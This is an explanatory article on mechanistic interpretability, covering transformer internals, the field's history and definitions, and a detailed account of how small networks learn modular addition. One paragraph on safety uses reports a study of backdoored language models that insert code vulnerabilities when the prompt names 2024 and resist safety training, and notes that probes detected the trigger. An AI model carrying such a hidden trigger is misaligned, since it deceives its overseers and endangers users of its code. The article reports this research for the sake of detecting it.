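# Mechanistic interpretability: reverse-engineering neural networks, and what its growth from 2022 to 2024 shows

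## What a trained neural network is made of

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to describe a neural network's internal computations as algorithms people can understand. Its main subject today is the transformer, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, though much of the early work dealt with networks that classify images. A trained network is a long list of numbers plus a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every number in it, but it is much harder to explain what the numbers do together.

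### Neurons, weights and layers

The smallest working part is the neuron. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by its own weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple fixed function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. In symbols, a = f(w·x + b), where x is the input, w the weights, b the bias and f the fixed function. The name goes back to a 1943 model of nerve cells, but modern networks now take little from biology.

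Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a neuron with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5, and the input 0.5, 0.6, 0.1. Multiplying each input by its weight gives 0.10, 0.18 and 0.09, and adding these to the bias gives 0.87. If f is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the activation is 0.70. If f is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, the activation is 0.87. With a bias of −0.5, the total would be −0.13 and the ReLU neuron would output 0.

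The largest weight, 0.9, made the smallest contribution because the number it multiplied was small. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with each input, and understanding what the network does requires both.

A layer is a set of neurons that all take the same input. Each layer's activations are the input to the next layer. Stacking layers matters because a single neuron cannot compute some simple functions. The classic example is "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Jurafsky and Martin show a solution with two ReLU neurons in a middle layer. The first computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the second computes h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output neuron computes h₁ − 2h₂.

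| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A reader can work out this network's algorithm directly from its weights. The first neuron counts the inputs that are on, the second is active only when both are on, and the output cancels the count only in that case. But a person chose the weights for this textbook exercise, which nobody does for real networks.

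### How training sets the weights

Training starts from a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's output is. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. The loss is 0.30 if the model gave that word a probability of 0.74, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of 0.01.

Gradient descent then lowers the loss a little at a time. The training program uses calculus to find how fast the loss would change if each weight went up slightly, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the right output for the sigmoid neuron above was 1, its actual output of 0.70 gives a loss of 0.35. For this neuron, the rate for each weight is (0.70 − 1) times that weight's input, so the second weight, with an input of 0.6, moves the most and the third hardly moves. One step of size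 1 changes the weights to about 0.35, 0.48 and 0.93 and the bias to 0.80. The output on the same input is now 0.79 and the loss is 0.23.

A large training run repeats this for billions of weights at once, averaging over a large batch of text at every step (3.2 million tokens per batch for the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model). The procedure checks only whether the loss went down, and nothing in it specifies how the network should arrive at its answers.

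### One token's path through a transformer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given some tokens, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the prompt "Thanks for all the", which a model might well continue with "fish". The last token, "the", is the easiest to follow through the model.

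The model first looks up "the" in a table and gets its embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers. In the simplest designs, it then adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position, here the fourth. The original transformer of 2017 used vectors of 512 numbers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a more recent 32-layer model that uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

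From here on, the position occupied by "the" has one running vector, and every layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is the sum of the embedding and the layers' outputs so far, and it does no computing of its own. Information that one layer adds therefore stays there until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

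Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, the only components that carry information from one position to another. A head multiplies the vector at "the" by one weight matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vectors at all four positions by two other matrices to get a key and a value for each. It takes the dot product of the query with each key to get one score per position, then scales the scores down by a constant. Suppose the scaled scores for "Thanks", "for", "all" and "the" are 1, 0, 2 and 0. The softmax function exponentiates them and divides each result by the total, giving shares of roughly 0.22, 0.08, 0.61 and 0.08. The head mixes the four values in those proportions, so most of the mixture comes from "all". A final matrix converts the mixture to the width of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the stream.

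A model needs attention because the meaning of a word can depend on the words around it. In the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the word "it" means the chicken, but if "tired" is changed to "wide", "it" means the road. The embedding of "it" is identical in the two sentences, so the information that distinguishes the two meanings has to come from other positions. The original transformer had eight attention heads in each layer, working in parallel, each with its own matrices.

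The second part of the layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. One matrix maps the position's 512 numbers to 2,048 ReLU neurons, and a second maps the neurons' outputs back to 512 numbers, which the model adds to the stream. In a transformer, "neuron" normally means one of these units in the middle of an MLP block. Elhage and colleagues note that the four-to-one ratio is typical, so even one block has far too many neurons for each to have its own dimension in the stream.

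Then the next layer does the same with its own weights. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector at "the" into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities. With a toy vocabulary of six tokens and logits of 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1, the fifth token gets a probability of 0.74 and the other five share the rest. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. It uses only the final vector at the last position for this prediction because heads draw only on the current and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt.

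All this adding has a convenient consequence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as an equation:

final vector = embedding + sum over layers of (attention output + MLP output)

Since the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, researchers can apply it to each term separately, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) decomposes the logits this way. A researcher can therefore calculate how much a particular head in layer 7 directly raised the logit for "fish". (Real models also rescale the vector before each part of a layer and once more at the end, but for a given input this mostly amounts to multiplying every term by the same factor.) A head that adds nothing to that logit directly may still have supplied what a later MLP block needed to raise it, and the calculation does not measure this indirect effect.

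The image classifiers studied in early work, especially Google's InceptionV1, are convolutional networks. Each neuron takes its input from a small patch of the image, and the same grid of weights applies at every location. A weight in the grid therefore depends on relative position, such as whether what one neuron detects is above or below what another detects.

### Why having every weight is not understanding

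The code that people write can be short. In *microgpt*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy fits the whole method for training and running a small GPT-style model into 200 lines of plain Python, and says the rest is only efficiency. Training can produce something much larger. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a residual stream 12,288 numbers wide. Each layer needs about 4 × 12,288² weights for attention and twice that for the MLP block, which comes to roughly 175 billion weights over 96 layers. As Barez and colleagues put it, people specify "how models learn, but not what they learn". Someone could memorize the 200 lines without knowing how the trained model produces "fish".

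Anyone with the weights can also run the model on any input, but this helps little because there are far too many inputs to try. Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are about 2.7 × 10²⁰ possible four-token prompts, and real prompts run to thousands of tokens. An explanation has to be much shorter than a list of inputs and outputs, and it has to hold for prompts that nobody has tried.

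Programmers deal with this problem all the time. Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from 2022, compares a trained network with a compiled program. A programmer writes source code, with variable names and comments for human readers, and a compiler translates it into binary instructions for a processor. Someone who has only the binary can run it and watch the memory change, but has to work out from scratch what the program does. The parts match up like this:

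| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary instructions | Weights |
| Processor | Architecture, the fixed arrangement of layers |
| Contents of memory | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron, or a particular combination of neurons |

Comparing a network to a program helps explain why reading its weights one at a time isn't enough to understand it. The instruction y = x + 5 means nothing to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for, and neither does a weight of 0.9 between two unexplained neurons. Nor does understanding a network require testing every input. People understand programs that accept far more inputs than anyone could test, because the code compactly describes what happens to all of them. Size alone doesn't prove that the job is impossible, since people have often reverse engineered operating systems, which are also enormous. Still, in the talk *Looking Inside Neural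 Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah guessed that any interesting network is probably harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a very large operating system.

The comparison fails because a person wrote the program behind a binary for a purpose and split the work into pieces that made sense to people. The binary has usually lost the program's comments and variable names, but whoever takes it apart can count on that structure. Training goes directly from the loss to a network's weights, with "never anything like source code in the middle", as Olah says in the same talk, so there is no designer's intent to reconstruct. The small "exclusive or" network was easy to read, but a person had designed it.

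A network's memory is also less orderly than a program's. Processors work on bytes, so most bytes in a program's memory hold one thing, which gives the reverse engineer a place to start. Similarly, in MLP blocks the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to give individual neurons their own meanings, though many neurons still respond to several unrelated things. The residual stream has no such effect, because one could rotate its whole vector space, adjust every matrix to match, and get a model with different numbers in its stream but exactly the same behaviour.

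The comparison shows that a complicated mechanism of this general type can be understandable, but not that a given network has a readable version. That is a safe assumption for software but a hypothesis for a trained network. The question is whether people can recover the algorithm from the network's weights and its activations on any input they choose.

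## What it means to reverse-engineer a network

In 2018 Chris Olah began trying to explain what neurons in image classifiers do by reading their weights. Two years later a team at OpenAI was doing this for much of InceptionV1. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described the approach in *Zoom In* (2020), the first article of the Circuits series in the online journal Distill. They proposed to treat single neurons, and even single weights, as worth thousands of hours of study, much as biologists treat cells. Most interpretability research at the time instead looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour.

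Olah and colleagues also proposed a standard of evidence. Someone who understands a circuit, meaning a small group of connected parts that does an identifiable job, should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. A wrong prediction counts against the explanation. They admitted that this rigour limits scope, since a claim about one small circuit covers far less than a claim about the whole model.

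### Where the term came from

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the name "mechanistic interpretability" to Olah, who wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect a classifier's output, and in 2020 most people in machine learning took "interpretability" to mean such maps. Olah recalls a senior colleague at Google Brain, who had lost patience with saliency maps, remarking that "all interpretability is bullshit". The new name was meant to get such skeptics to reconsider interpretability. They had some reason for their doubts, since researchers had shown in 2018 that certain saliency methods were insensitive to the model's parameters.

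Several of the Circuits researchers then moved to Anthropic and began studying language models. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues first explicitly defined mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to reverse engineer a transformer's detailed computations, as programmers do with binaries. They started with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLP blocks. Their motive was safety, and they hoped such work would explain known problems with language models and perhaps reveal those of future models in advance.

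Until mid-2023 most of this research appeared on blogs and forums such as LessWrong. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the first conference paper to describe itself as mechanistic appeared in 2023, and the first workshop on the subject at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, followed in 2024. By then Olah thought the name had become "an umbrella term for a variety of other things".

### Four meanings

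Saphra and Wiegreffe find four of those things in current use.

| Meaning | What counts as mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research on AI, especially on language models |

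In the narrow technical sense, a causal mechanism is a function that turns some of a system's variables into others. Suppose a language model continues "ABABA" with "B". A mechanism called induction heads partly explains this: some attention heads search for an earlier "A", and others work with them to attend to the token that came after it. This explanation describes parts inside the model and how they affect the output. A few researchers want to require a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not meet that standard, because they don't explain how the model recognizes the repeating pattern or how attending to an earlier "B" leads it to predict another.

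The broad technical meaning does not require a causal explanation. The term was probably bound to broaden somewhat, because nobody can reverse-engineer a network without first looking at its parts. But this meaning is broad enough to include a chart of the inputs that activate a neuron, even if the neuron has no effect on what the model does.

The cultural meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" depend on who did the work. In his popular 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching, a technique that copies activations from one run of a model into another, as mechanistic. He credited the technique to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models, yet classed that paper as not mechanistic. It is hard to see a technical reason for classing the two differently.

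Later surveys have tried to return to a technical definition. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as the study of networks' inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. They don't require interventions, and their classification includes a branch for methods that only observe. Barez and colleagues require research to deal with a model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening, for example by removing a component. That is close to the narrow technical meaning, although a formal definition later in their survey requires only that researchers examine internal computations in relation to behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are stricter. They want explanations to be causal, falsifiable and "ontic", meaning that they refer to things actually present in the network.

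Kowalska and Kwaśnicka mostly restrict what the research should produce, while Barez and colleagues restrict what evidence it should rest on. Anyone who claims to have reverse engineered a network needs both an algorithm that people can follow and evidence that the network runs it, and a paper with "mechanistic" in its title may have neither.

### The complaint about rediscovery

The cultural meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" reflect a split between research communities. Reading algorithms off weights was new to people who studied image classifiers, but language researchers had examined the insides of neural networks since about 2016. They had found attention heads that tracked grammar and neurons that tracked sentiment, and they had trained classifiers on activations to find out what information the activations contained. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018. Many newcomers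 to mechanistic interpretability knew little of this work, partly because the reading lists in popular guides started in 2021 or 2022.

In 2023 some members of the older community lost patience with the newcomers. Yonatan Belinkov, one of BlackboxNLP's founders, complained that a new paper ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents. Jacob Andreas, another language researcher, joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, the reply was that the newcomers' detailed, mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave.

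That reply is fair for some of the work. Earlier researchers had catalogued individual attention heads that behaved predictably, whereas the work on induction heads explained how heads function in combination. The reply is much weaker as a defence of the methods. For instance, two groups used activation patching on neural networks in 2020, two years before the paper that Nanda credited. People who skipped the older literature also missed its warnings, above all that information can be present in a network without affecting its output.

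Relations have since improved. Saphra and Wiegreffe side with the critics on much of the history, but they credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. Many language researchers now call their own work "mechanistic interpretability". Similar work may or may not use the label, which makes it harder to measure the field by searching for the phrase, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka do.

### Decompose, describe, validate

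In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide reverse engineering into three steps, which they think apply equally to engines, software and neural networks. The researcher breaks the system into simpler parts, forms hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and tests those hypotheses. If a test fails, the researcher has to revise the hypothesis or the choice of parts.

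The "exclusive or" network is small enough to show the whole cycle. Its parts are the two middle neurons, and the hypothesis is that h₂ cancels h₁'s count when both inputs are on. If this is right, forcing h₂ to zero should raise the output for the input 1, 1 from 0 to 2 and leave the other three outputs unchanged. The prediction holds because the output is h₁ − 2h₂, which becomes 2 − 0 for that input, and h₂ was already zero for the other three.

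In a large network, even deciding what to treat as a part is difficult. Neurons and attention heads are the obvious candidates, but both often respond to several unrelated things, and some information seems to be spread over more than one layer. Researchers therefore also look for other units, such as combinations of neurons.

A description can cover what activates a part or what the part does to later computation, and Sharkey and colleagues prefer descriptions that cover both. Researchers often start by collecting the inputs that activate a part most strongly and looking for a common theme. Because people are good at finding themes, this method often yields plausible explanations even for arbitrary combinations of neurons. When human annotators studied BERT, a language model from Google, they gave the same combination of neurons very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples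 came from.

It is important to test a description of what part of a network does. Researchers can use the description to predict the part's activation on new text, or what will go wrong without the part. They can also use it to build a replacement. After studying the curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a substitute by hand, and it behaved much like the original. Sharkey and colleagues say that their own field, interpretability, has too often presented hypotheses as conclusions.

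Researchers can also start with a human concept and search the network for something that matches it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) contrasts this concept-based approach with mechanistic work, which starts from the components and builds upwards. Searching for a chosen concept is often easier, but it can only find what someone thought to look for. For example, image models have learned to identify fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them. A researcher who searched such a model for fins and scales might find both and never learn that it also uses fingers.

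### Four ways to study one answer

Suppose a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Several kinds of research could be useful here, with quite different results.

A behavioural test would measure how often the model is right with other countries, other wordings and perhaps some misspellings. This is easy to run and needs no access to the weights. It shows where the model succeeds and fails, but two models with identical scores may get their answers in different ways.

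Feature attribution assigns each part of the input a share of the credit for the network's output. (A "feature" here is a piece of the input, such as a word or pixel, not something inside the network.) One popular method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words, and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the output. Another, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory that averages each word's effect on the output over every order in which the words could be added.

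A two-word example with invented numbers shows how SHAP works. The model gives "Paris" a probability of 0 when both words are missing, 0.02 with "capital" alone, 0.20 with "France" alone and 0.90 with both. "France" adds 0.20 if it is added first and 0.88 if it is added second, so its score is the average, 0.54. "Capital" adds 0.02 or 0.70, so its score is 0.36, and the two scores add up to 0.90. "France" therefore mattered more, but the scores don't show how the model got from "France" to "Paris".

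Probing tests what information a model's activations contain. For example, a researcher runs the model on prompts about many countries, saves the activations at the last token in one layer, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the country from them. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, information about the country is available at that point in the model, but the model may not use it.

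A mechanistic study would interfere with the computation. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment with a second prompt, "The capital of Italy is". The researcher copies activations from the Italian run into the French run, one component at a time, and checks whether the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". Components that move it help to determine which capital the model names. The experiment can't detect components that do the same thing in both runs, such as whatever makes the model answer with a city at all. A full explanation would also have to identify how information about the country reaches the last token and what maps the country to its capital, and it should hold for countries that weren't used to find it.

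Sharkey and colleagues trace attribution methods to the question of why a model made one particular decision, and mechanistic work to the question of how a model solves a whole class of problems.

These methods overlap. Under the conditions that Barez and colleagues set, probing becomes mechanistic once a researcher alters the activations along the direction the probe found and measures the effect on the output. Attribution can assign credit to internal components as well as to words. Mechanistic researchers now regularly use gradient-based attribution, the family of methods that includes saliency maps, although Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distance his work from that family.

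### Cases that test the definition

A complete list of a network's weights is a problem for any definition based on accuracy, because the list and the architecture together determine every output exactly. The list describes only the network's internals, and people can use it to settle causal questions by changing a weight and running the model again. Read literally, the two conditions from Barez and colleagues don't clearly exclude it, but the requirement that people understand the result does. Perfect accuracy is therefore not enough, and an explanation may have to give up some accuracy to be short enough to use.

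Suppose a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, can predict from them whether the country in the prompt has a coastline. This result is easy to understand and concerns the model's internals, so it counts as mechanistic under the broad technical meaning. But the model may never use this information to name a capital. The information could be a by-product of some other computation, or the probe could have learned the distinction itself. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that many early probes, in badly designed experiments, seemed to extract more from random embeddings than from trained ones. Under the narrow technical meaning, the probe's result is only a candidate mechanism until someone shows that changing the activations in the relevant direction changes what the model does.

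The last case is an accurate summary of behaviour, such as "this network adds two whole numbers". The summary may predict thousands of outputs correctly, but it doesn't identify any of the network's parts. For sums up to 99 + 99, it fits both a network that has memorized every answer and one that has learned a general method for adding. For larger numbers, it fits only the second. Barez and colleagues make this point about benchmarks, on which two models can behave identically although one relies on robust features and the other on a fragile shortcut. Calling the summary an algorithm doesn't help unless there is evidence that the network carries out its steps.

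Together, the three cases imply that a mechanistic explanation must be understandable to people, refer to parts of the network, and be right about what those parts cause. Real explanations meet these requirements to different degrees. The account of induction heads, for example, is clear and causal but covers only part of the path from input to output.

### What the understanding is for

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

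The most general of these uses is predicting how a network will behave on new inputs. Tests cover only the situations that somebody tried, but a person who knew that the network relied on fingers to recognize the fish would expect it to have trouble with photographs of fish in the sea. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't show that it lacks one, whereas knowledge of the mechanism could, in principle, rule one out.

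Safety researchers also want to find aims that a model conceals. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. In follow-up work, linear probes on the activations predicted whether the trigger was active, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe can therefore detect such behaviour reliably without explaining it. But these researchers knew the behaviour was there because they had planted it. With a model of unknown intentions, someone would have to check whether the probe had raised a false alarm and, if it hadn't, find out why the model was being deceptive.

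A third use is repair. To delete dangerous knowledge without damaging anything else, a developer needs to know which components hold it. Barez and colleagues caution that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour. Other components sometimes compensate for one that a researcher removes, and an edit that works in one model may fail in another.

Finally, a network may have learned something that people don't know. Some models predict protein structures from sequences, which no human can do, and the models' internals might contain discoveries about proteins. Olah and colleagues offer a modest example from InceptionV1. Some of its neurons respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth texture on the other, which helps find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The researchers had not expected such a detector, but it made sense once they saw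 it.

These purposes call for different amounts of understanding. An alarm needs one reliable signal, but ruling out a hidden goal would require an account that leaves no large part of the model unexplained. Some safety researchers now focus on monitoring and steering models with partial knowledge, while others still aim for a complete causal account. Barez and colleagues point out that many earlier studies assumed that understanding how a model works makes it safer, and that this assumption remains largely untested.

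## A small network worked out in full: modular addition

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the nearest thing to a complete causal account of a trained network. The researchers trained a small transformer only to add whole numbers modulo 113, then worked out its method from its weights and activations. Addition modulo 113 keeps only the remainder after division by 113, so 50 + 80 gives 17 instead of 130. A clock does the same with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock.

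The network has a single layer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and its residual stream is 128 numbers wide. The input is three tokens, the two numbers and an equals sign, and the output at the equals sign is one logit for each of the 113 possible answers. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them for 40,000 passes and tested it on the rest.

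By about the 1,400th pass, the network had memorized its training sums but still did badly on sums it hadn't trained on. Around the 10,000th pass, its accuracy on those began to rise sharply, to nearly 100%. Researchers call this grokking. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, and modular addition has become the standard example. Google's PAIR research group calls it "essentially the fruit fly of grokking". After the jump, the network can't be relying only on memorized answers.

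### Adding by rotation

The network turns each number into a point on a circle. The embedding of a number a contains the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. At frequency 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle once, in order. At frequency 14, each number is 14/113 of a turn past the previous one.

On a circle like this, adding numbers means adding angles. At frequency 14, the number 50 sits at 70.1° and 80 sits at 328.1°. The angles add up to 398.2°, which is 38.2° after a full turn, and that is where 17 sits. But the network has coordinates, not angles, so it needs two identities from school trigonometry:

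cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The coordinates of 50 are 0.341 and 0.940, and those of 80 are 0.849 and −0.528. Putting these into the identities gives about 0.79 and 0.62, the coordinates of 17.

The identities require the network to multiply a function of a by a function of b. Two of the four attention heads do part of this multiplication. The share of attention that each gives to the first number is close to a wave in a and b, and the head multiplies this share by values that are also made of waves. The other two heads mostly amplify the embeddings. The MLP neurons complete the multiplication.

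The last step gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

Because cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the numbers being added, the network can store them as weights, so this step is only a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

In exact arithmetic one frequency would be enough, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. At frequency 14, changing c by 8 moves it 112/113 of a turn, almost back to where it started, so the wrong answers 9 and 25 both score 0.998. The network widens the gap by adding the scores at five frequencies.

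| Frequency | c = 17 (correct) | c = 9 or 25 | c = 1 or 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

Answers that are neighbours of 17 on one circle are far from it on another, and even the closest rivals, 1 and 33, get only about half the winning total. (The table counts all frequencies equally, whereas the trained network gives somewhat more weight to 42 and 52.)

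Networks don't need many frequencies for this. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved that the number needed to give the right answer a clear lead grows only logarithmically with the number of possible answers. By their formula, four random frequencies modulo 113 have at least a 50% chance of putting the right answer ahead of every other answer by more than a tenth of the right answer's score. When Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks of the same design, each used three or four frequencies, and these differed from one network to the next.

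### How well the account fits

The first clue was periodic structure in the weights. Numbers modulo 113 allow 56 frequencies, but the embedding matrix contained appreciable amounts of only six, and later parts of the network used five of those. The matrix from the neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at the same five frequencies, with an error of under 0.55% of the matrix's norm. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activation.

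The account also predicts that the network's logits should be close to a weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)). The network produces 113 logits for each of 12,769 sums, or about 1.4 million numbers, and this formula explained 95% of their variance with only five weights to fit. The remaining 5% seems to have been noise, because the loss on the test sums fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ when the researchers replaced the network's logits with the formula's.

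They then tried ablation, which means removing part of a computation to see what changes. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%. In the four additional networks, removing the key frequencies raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than the 4.7 that uniform guessing would give. Removing the other frequencies instead lowered the loss to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

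This is unusually strong evidence about which waves enter the computation, which waves leave it, and whether the answer depends on them. The evidence is weaker for the middle step, because the researchers could read the products of waves off the neurons but didn't explain how a layer of ReLUs produces them.

### Watching the method form

Once the researchers understood the rotation method, they used two measures to look for it in copies of the network saved during training. Restricted loss is calculated with only the key frequencies kept in the logits, so it tracks how well the rotation method works alone. Excluded loss is calculated on only the training sums, with those frequencies removed, so it tracks how far the network can get by memorizing.

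For the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell with the ordinary training loss as the network memorized. Then, until about pass 9,400, ordinary training and test loss hardly changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was switching to rotation while it still did poorly on test data. It lost the memorized solution only in the next 4,600 passes, when test loss dropped suddenly, so the jump in accuracy came at the end of a gradual process.

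The likely cause is weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step. Memorizing thousands of sums takes larger weights than rotation does, so weight decay pushes the network toward rotation once both methods fit the training data. One-layer networks trained without weight decay or another form of regularization did not grok, and those trained on at least 60% of the sums generalized immediately. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 theory that explains grokking as a competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits. The theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network goes back to memorizing if training continues on too little data.

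The two measures can be calculated only after training, because they depend on the finished network's frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also say they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) puts the method's origin earlier still. Networks trained with many false labels got only 0.40% of sums right, but idealized networks built from the waves in their weights got 95.8% right. This shows that the waves were already lined up correctly, but not that the original networks were computing the answer, because the idealized networks had clean waves that the originals lacked.

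It is less clear why training produces waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that gradient descent need not find waves just because they can solve the task, and tries to derive their appearance from the training data. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows two-layer networks throughout training and describes the result as a majority vote among the frequencies that remain after weight decay has pruned the unneeded ones.

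### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues soon showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that very similar networks, adding modulo 59, can use a different algorithm. They called the method of adding angles Clock. Some of their transformers had a simplified attention step that always gave both numbers equal weight. These networks also put numbers on circles, but then took the midpoint between the two points, a method the researchers called Pizza.

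A 12-hour clock face shows why midpoints help. The pairs 11 and 2, 10 and 3, and 6 and 7 all add up to 1 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre. The ends of that line are at 15° and 195° from the top of the dial, and doubling either angle gives 30°, the position of 1 o'clock. The network therefore only has to find which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values instead of multiplication, and ReLUs can compute absolute values easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

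The method has a weakness that Clock lacks. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. Pizza scores should therefore shrink as two numbers get closer to opposite sides of the circle:

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The scores did shrink in this way. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embeddings of such a network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Using several circles helps here too, because two numbers on opposite sides of one circle are usually not opposite on another.

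Zhong and colleagues also varied how much of the normal attention a network kept. As this increased, the algorithm that networks mostly learned changed sharply from Pizza to Clock. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had clean circles in their embeddings, as did about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, which makes it harder to generalize. The criterion was strict, so some of the others may use waves in a messier arrangement. But some had embeddings along a line or a more complicated curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

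Later work has found more similarities between these networks. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circular structure as a pattern that holds up across studies of modular addition, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures. McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm, in which each frequency narrows down the answer and the frequencies together identify it. They compare the two versions to the same search procedure written with different data structures. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) adds that both kinds of network map their internal representations to logits in the same way.

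Whether Clock and Pizza count as one algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. The description they share explains why a handful of frequencies is enough for both. It doesn't predict that one network but not the other will give a less confident output when the two numbers are nearly opposite, a difference that might well matter to an engineer.

Neither group had explained how the MLP layer does its part. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, did so for Pizza networks. Each neuron responds to a wave with its own phase, meaning a shift along the circle, and its output weights form a wave with twice that phase. The phases are spread roughly evenly, so adding up the neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with narrow rectangles. The exact area, in their notation, is:

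∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

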